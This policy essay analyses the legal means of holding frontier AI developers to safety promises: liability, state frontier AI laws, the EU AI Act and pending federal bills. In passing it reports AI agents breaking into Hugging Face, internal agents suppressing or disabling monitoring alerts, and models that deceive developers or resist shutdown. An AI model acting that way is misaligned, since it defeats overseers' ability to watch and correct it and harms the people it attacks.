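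The more specific a safety claim, the easier it is for investors to challenge. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that its safety claims had been false, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. But in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court dismissed a suit over a health insurer's statements that it had policies for complying with the law and took integrity seriously. The court considered these statements too general for investors to rely on.

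Investors can recover only what they lost on their shares. If a listed developer's AI agents attacked another company, that company would get nothing from a shareholder suit. A broken promise that never became public would not move the share price, so investors would have no loss to claim.

### Negligence and the industry standard

People injured by a careless developer can sue even if it promised nothing. They must show what reasonable care required, and courts often look at what other companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm because neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but the court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

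OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out over a problem common to all laboratories resembles the argument that the tug owners lost. Common practice may also be a poor guide to safe testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

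A SAFA standard would give courts something more definite to apply. A developer that skipped a test its competitors had agreed was necessary would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably. If it ran the test, it could cite that as evidence of care, though a court could still find the standard too weak. SAFA might also be liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict for a plaintiff who had caught HIV from a transfusion, against a trade association that had not recommended a screening test for donated blood.

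Proving that carelessness caused the injury is often harder. Someone harmed by the developer that cut its testing to two days would have to show that four weeks of tests would probably have found the flaw, and that the developer would then have fixed it. Internal documents can help. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

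Many victims of a cyberattack would also face a rule that limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's supreme court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' own property. A company that lost sales because an AI agent disabled somebody else's server could face the same obstacle.

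### Promises given in exchange for something

A public pledge is rarely a contract because nobody gives the company anything in return. ABC News reports that President Trump called the White House accord only "morally" binding. A person who reasonably relied on a clear promise can sometimes sue without a contract, but few of the pledges are clear enough. A hospital buying a model can protect itself better by writing a promised test into the purchase agreement, so that it can claim damages if the developer skips the test.

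OpenAI made firmer promises to California and Delaware in October 2025, when it needed both states not to block its conversion into a more conventional company. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware set parallel conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be that the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

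This agreement is more useful than a pledge because a public official is a party to it. But California could bargain for it only because state law already gave the attorney general authority over charitable assets, and OpenAI had begun as a non-profit. The state would not have this leverage over a developer founded as an ordinary company. The agreement also governs how directors make decisions more than which tests the company must run. California's November suit makes two claims, neither for breach of this agreement.

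### Liability as an alternative to a new regulator

Liability has advantages over both SAFA and a new agency. It applies to Meta or a start-up whether or not they join a standards body, and a court can force a developer to hand over documents. The government doesn't have to predict which precaution will work, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them.

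The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, which is probably true of frontier AI. It works badly when a company could escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though that is less than half the expected harm.

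Liability also usually comes late. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick by legal standards, but a final judgment could take years. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous practice before anyone else is hurt, but a plaintiff first has to know about it.

A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. None of these laws required Anthropic to promise to pause, and a company that openly drops such a promise before breaking it does not deceive anyone about what it will do next. Vague wording can also reduce exposure. When a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, the company said it had complied and that its safety report clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026).

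When a company publishes safety problems it has found, its disclosures can be used against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. The state is right to use that evidence, but lawyers at a rival company may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings.

Enforcement also depends heavily on who holds office. Bonta sued OpenAI even though the company matters to California's budget. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Another attorney general might not have sued. In November, Democrats won attorney general's offices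 in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so enforcement priorities in those states may change even if the law stays the same.

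## What state laws and the EU AI Act can compel

Consumer and liability law usually reaches developers only after they have misled or injured someone. Laws written for frontier AI can require precautions beforehand, and they apply equally to Meta and the companies building SAFA. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025, and the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models. Two more California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover AI auditors.

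| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Meet state criteria; report annually | Government Operations Agency | Loss of the designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
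| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling covered AI audits | Register and stay independent | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Removal from the register, plus whatever follows a referral | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
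| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus an annual outside audit | Attorney general; the state emergency agency | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

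In early December 2026, only SB 53 and the EU rules impose duties on developers.

### Whom the laws bind

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

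The revenue test leaves a gap in enforcement. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model above the computing threshold. It would have to publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in all three state laws covers only large frontier developers, so the laboratory would face no fine under that clause for ignoring these duties.

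A computing threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. Next year a developer could train a model with the same ability using about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and none of the three state laws would cover it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

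The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower than the one in state laws and easier to adjust. The Commission can change it without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and developers of open-weight models get no exemption from the systemic-risk duties.

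### Making a developer follow its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the tests a model must pass. But if the developer breaks its own rules, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

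Requiring developers to publish a safety framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but leaves the content to the company, which knows its models better than officials do. It also gives a competitor that would otherwise publish nothing, such as a large developer that ignored its Seoul pledge, a reason to write a framework.

As under consumer law, a vaguer promise carries less legal risk. The developer in the earlier example promised outside experts time to test each major model for biological risks, then released one before they had finished. It has broken the law if its framework guarantees the experts four weeks and they got two days, but probably not if the framework says only that it will consult experts "where appropriate".

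The developer could also change the framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so on a literal reading it could drop the four-week guarantee, release the model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, and it could not mislead the public about whether it was following its framework. But a change like Anthropic's in February, which removed the company's commitment to pause, is lawful under SB 53 if the company publishes the new version and a justification.

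A third way to limit the risk is to keep two documents, as OpenAI does. If the state can enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53, the company can put its more ambitious promises in the Preparedness Framework. This approach offers limited protection, since California is citing the Preparedness Framework in its suit as evidence of deception.

New York's law works in almost the same way. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, though their wording differs slightly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A court might find it easier to reject a vague framework under New York's wording.

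New York can add rules without going back to its legislature, which is the more important difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has the power to make these rules. How far that power extends will depend on the office's first regulations and on any court challenge to them. The department wrote detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017, so it has experience with this kind of work.

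These laws could give some of SAFA's standards legal force. All three states require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If SAFA set a four-week minimum for outside testing and a developer copied it into its framework, an attorney general could enforce that minimum. The developer could decline to copy it, but would still have to describe publicly its approach to such standards.

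### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act sets broad duties and lets companies use a more detailed code to show that they meet them. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not specify how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail.

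Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to writing a framework, reporting on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and usually bringing in independent evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They also agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As at Seoul, each company defines what is acceptable, but it must now justify its definition to a regulator.

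The Act gave developers a reason to cooperate in drafting the code, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025. The code is also temporary in principle. Once the EU adopts formal technical standards, a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover, a benefit that signing the code does not provide.

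OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Meta faces no fine for refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, but it still has to meet every duty in the Act. It must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate by preparing a legal and technical case, whereas signatories can point to the code. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory may pay less.

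Signing also has a drawback, because a signatory commits to specific measures where the Act states only general duties. A company confident in its own methods might reasonably prefer to argue that they comply. But Meta is still subject to the regulator if it doesn't sign, whereas it could avoid SAFA's oversight by not joining. Its 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, so a maximum fine based on that year would be almost $5 billion.

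### Finding out about a breach

All the state laws rely first on what developers report. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after it has good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states require a report to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

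The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

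July's attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents injured nobody, so it may not qualify as a reportable incident under the state's frontier AI law. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring, but OpenAI could reply that they did not, or that their behaviour did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, though it's less clear how the EU rules apply to a model that is still in testing.

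According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, made the assessments of internally used models confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The remaining whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who sees a colleague skip a test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no whistleblower section.

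Illinois does the most to check what developers say about themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require an independent annual audit of large frontier developers. Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees it as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification. The legislature passed the bill 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

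The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to everything reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

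These rules fill several gaps in the White House accord, which doesn't define independence or require anyone to publish an audit. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced false readings. A developer can forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents if it considers this necessary for security. Even the copy of the audit it sends to the state can have redactions. And the audit measures compliance with a framework the developer wrote.

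California has started by regulating auditors, before requiring developers to hire them. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". To write them, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may accept normal fees from the companies it assesses.

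SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Its main incentive is that a completed audit counts as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't decide the case. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for AI audits. That commission would have done some of the work now planned for SAFA.

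AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell an audit. From 2029 it will bar unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The final bill makes the wait much shorter, which gives auditors who hope to work for a developer more reason to please it.

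SAFA also plans to certify auditors, and its system could conflict with California's. A SAFA-certified auditor would still need to register in California to sell a covered audit there. The state could instead draw on SAFA's criteria, since SB 813 requires it to consider standards from outside organisations.

The European Commission has more direct powers of investigation than these laws give any state agency. It can demand documents, and if they are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The provider must give access through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code, and the Commission can fine it for refusing.

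### Who decides, and whether a fine deters

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general decides whether to sue for the main penalties, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York and Illinois acts, and only the attorney general can seek California's SB 53 penalty. In the EU, the Commission investigates, decides whether the company broke the law and sets the fine. It must first let the company respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

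To compare these penalties with what a developer might gain, suppose it earns an extra $100 million by skipping a safety test and launching early, and has a 25% chance of being caught and penalised. The expected cost of a penalty is its size multiplied by that chance. Skipping the test is unprofitable when the expected cost exceeds the gain, so the break-even probability of being penalised is the gain divided by the penalty.

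Assume that membership of an industry body is worth $40 million to the developer, and that its worldwide turnover is $40 billion.

| Penalty | Size | Expected cost at 25% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from the body | $40 million | $10 million | None; too small even if certain |
| State fine for a first violation | $1 million | $250,000 | None; too small even if certain |
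| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $300 million | 8.3% |

Expulsion would deter this developer more than the state fine, because it would lose $40 million, compared with $1 million from the fine. For expulsion to offset the gain at a 25% chance of detection, membership would have to be worth $400 million. That might happen if insurers and large customers required membership, but membership in a new body is unlikely to be worth that much at first.

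The EU result depends on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, $120 million, the expected cost would fall to $30 million, and the developer would gain by not complying unless its chance of being caught exceeded 83%. Delay also weakens deterrence. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine paid five years later is equivalent to about $745 million today, which raises the break-even chance of being caught to about 13%.

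Repeat violations could make the state fines much larger. In New York or Illinois, the developer would need 134 violations for the total penalty to reach $400 million, at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The laws don't specify whether one skipped test counts as a single violation, or as one for each day or each user. A court that counted by day or by user could turn a small fine into a serious one, but a developer can't know in advance how a court will count.

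The calculation also leaves out court orders. An order to withdraw the model until the developer finished the test could eliminate the $100 million gain. SB 53's penalty clause mentions only monetary penalties, but the attorney general could probably seek such an order under California's consumer law if a developer broke SB 53.

Reputation may matter more than any state fine. A hospital that learns a developer lied about its testing may cancel a contract worth far more than $1 million. Investors may sue over the same lie, and officials may examine the developer's next model more closely. Many companies also obey laws without calculating whether a breach would be profitable, because their staff object to breaking them or their directors fear personal liability.

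An industry body and a statute could deter more together than either would alone. If the EU had only a 5% chance of detecting the skipped test, its maximum fine would have an expected cost of $60 million, less than the gain. If SAFA's testers raised that chance to 25% by reporting breaches to the Commission, the expected cost would be $300 million. Members would have to agree to that reporting, and some might then be less open with the testers.

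### Whether a law can stop a release or a training run

None of the three state laws lets an official examine a model and refuse permission to release it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the final version is closer to California's law.

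New York and Illinois have a provision that resembles a licence. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the law's administrative costs. "Develop" covers training as well as release. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and officials have no power under either law to reject it because a model is dangerous. In Illinois the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

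A developer could give the states more power by promising more in its published framework. If the framework said that the developer would stop training when a model crossed a danger threshold, continuing would violate SB 53. The attorney general would still have to learn about the training run, prove that the model had crossed the threshold and persuade a court to act, and training might finish before then.

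The EU can go further. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A provider that withdraws its model from the EU would lose a large market, though it could keep selling the model elsewhere.

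These powers work best after release. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before it goes on sale, and it generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, as long as that use doesn't affect people's rights or provide a service to others. The Commission would struggle to stop an American developer from training such a model in the United States if the developer never offered it in Europe. Signatories to the code make a broader promise to halt development when risks are unacceptable, but this depends on their own judgement.

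All these laws therefore have a gap when a model speeds up AI research before its developer releases anything, which is the danger Jakub Pachocki's proposed capability limit addresses. States could learn of this danger from regular summaries of internal risk assessments. But California's SB 53 lets the developer set its own reporting schedule and gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, no power to order a halt.

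### Enforcement so far

The laws have had little time to work. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. Nothing public suggests the attorney general has sought a penalty over the model. California sued OpenAI in November under older consumer and nuisance law.

The older law may be more useful because it covers harm that falls short of a catastrophe and its penalties can multiply. SB 53 might treat the same conduct as a single failure to follow a framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. SB 53 can still help a case under the older law by making the company publish the promises and risk assessments that the state judges its conduct against.

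Outsiders can't yet tell how often developers report incidents under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These totals will cover only the incidents the agencies reviewed, so they won't include any that developers failed to report.

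The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and it appears to have announced no fines by early December. A fine this early would be surprising, since the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the company's defence. The Act also gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The lack of fines after four months is therefore weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

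States may find it harder to supply staff and expertise than legal powers. California and Illinois send incident reports to agencies that mostly deal with disasters such as fires and floods. New York chose a financial regulator, which has experience examining reluctant companies but will need to hire people who understand model training. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their agencies depend less on the state budget.

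California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, before the legislature replaced enrolment with compulsory registration. Even $10 million is small compared with the salaries and computing budgets that developers use to compete for the same experts.

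Testing is also expensive for the auditors. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator that depends on the company it is investigating for tools and computing time has a weaker claim to independence, however good its work is. California will have to decide in its criteria whether such help is acceptable.

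The only compulsory audits in these state laws are Illinois's, which begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer need only hire an auditor once a year, so the first public report might not appear until 2029. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which may be true of voluntary audits. In the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". Congress could still displace the state laws before the first Illinois report appears, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it.

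## Why Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

Members of Congress from both parties want national rules for frontier developers, but by early December 2026 they had not passed any. Their bills differ over who should examine a model, when officials may stop one, and whether states may keep stricter rules. Several committees also claim jurisdiction over parts of the subject, House leaders have not brought the bills to a vote, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

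### The main proposals

| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | Commerce Department; federal and participating state attorneys general | Emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
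| Trahan's November reworking | Adds wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of self-improving AI | No change reported | No change reported | Displaces only weaker state laws |
| American AI Security Act | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release | Commerce Department writes the rules; NSA reviews | Release generally depends on following NSA advice | None reported |
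| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, accept outside evaluation | Commerce Department | A federal judge can halt a model at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not release superintelligence; pause advanced development | A federal agency still to be created | The ban and the pause themselves | None reported |

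Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Like the state laws, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

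The verification organisation would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, while the auditors in Illinois only check whether a developer follows its own framework. A model would pass the bill's test if its anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while the damage could fall on anyone.

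The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by nearly the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. The risk would have to come from certain causes, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois give no state official this power, which would also cover training runs that the EU could not stop.

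The American AI Security Act would instead require a government review before every covered release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, with a possible 30-day extension. In the earlier example, outside experts needed six more weeks to finish a biological test. The NSA would need the extension to take that long. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed review team would leave some models unexamined.

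Anthropic's draft, which the company has shared with members of Congress, would make it harder to stop a model. It requires the same level of danger as the FRONTIER Act, and the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). All other agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in that clause because the government froze its models in June, but a judge would also protect other developers from an arbitrary order.

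Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the ban in September. Their bill would require developers to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. The ban could cover existing models if any one of these abilities were enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a model had to have them all, its developer might not learn that the ban applied until the model had resisted a shutdown.

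None of the proposals, as described, would require developers to join an industry body, so SAFA would stay voluntary under all of them. The FRONTIER Act could make some of SAFA's work less necessary, because the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. SAFA might have more influence over frameworks, because they would have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices.

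### What Amodei asked Congress for

On 30 November Dario Amodei asked for more than his company's draft contains, proposing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would also have to assess the risks of models they train and use only internally. If a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, its training or release could be blocked.

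The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a more capable model to help build later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If a developer finished a frontier model every 120 days, its newest model would be unavailable for this work 50% to 75% of the time, compared with about 12% under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The developer could still use the previous model during the wait, so work on later models would slow but not stop.

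The wait, like Anthropic's own rule, would be hard to police from outside, so Amodei's proposal depends on his embedded evaluators. If Congress copied the exemption for safety work, the evaluators would also have to decide which projects qualified.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection because orders under it expire, the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and the developer can challenge them in court.

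Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with it. Letting states exceed the minimum seems to conflict with Anthropic's draft, which would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Anthropic has changed its position, it has moved in the same direction as Trahan.

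### Preemption

Preemption draws many supporters to a federal bill but also makes the bill unacceptable to many opponents. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors presented a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. Trahan praised the bill in those terms in July, as did Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor.

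She and Obernolte had begun with a broader clause. Their discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time as the ban unless Congress renewed them.

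Labour unions and consumer groups attacked the clause at once. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called any attempt to tie the states' hands unacceptable (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Some industry groups supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry too.

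The July bill narrowed the clause. Its section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" would arguably let states keep enforcing laws they had already passed. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced this with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Once Democrats control the House, she will not need his vote there,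 but she will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide whether a state law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who that would be. For example, the federal law might give developers 72 hours to report any loss of control, while a state gives them 24 hours but covers only cases in which someone was hurt. The state deadline is shorter, but the federal rule covers more incidents, so a company could spend years in court over which one applies.

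The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a 1 December debate that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable complaint about AI laws in general, but it is weaker against frontier laws because their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

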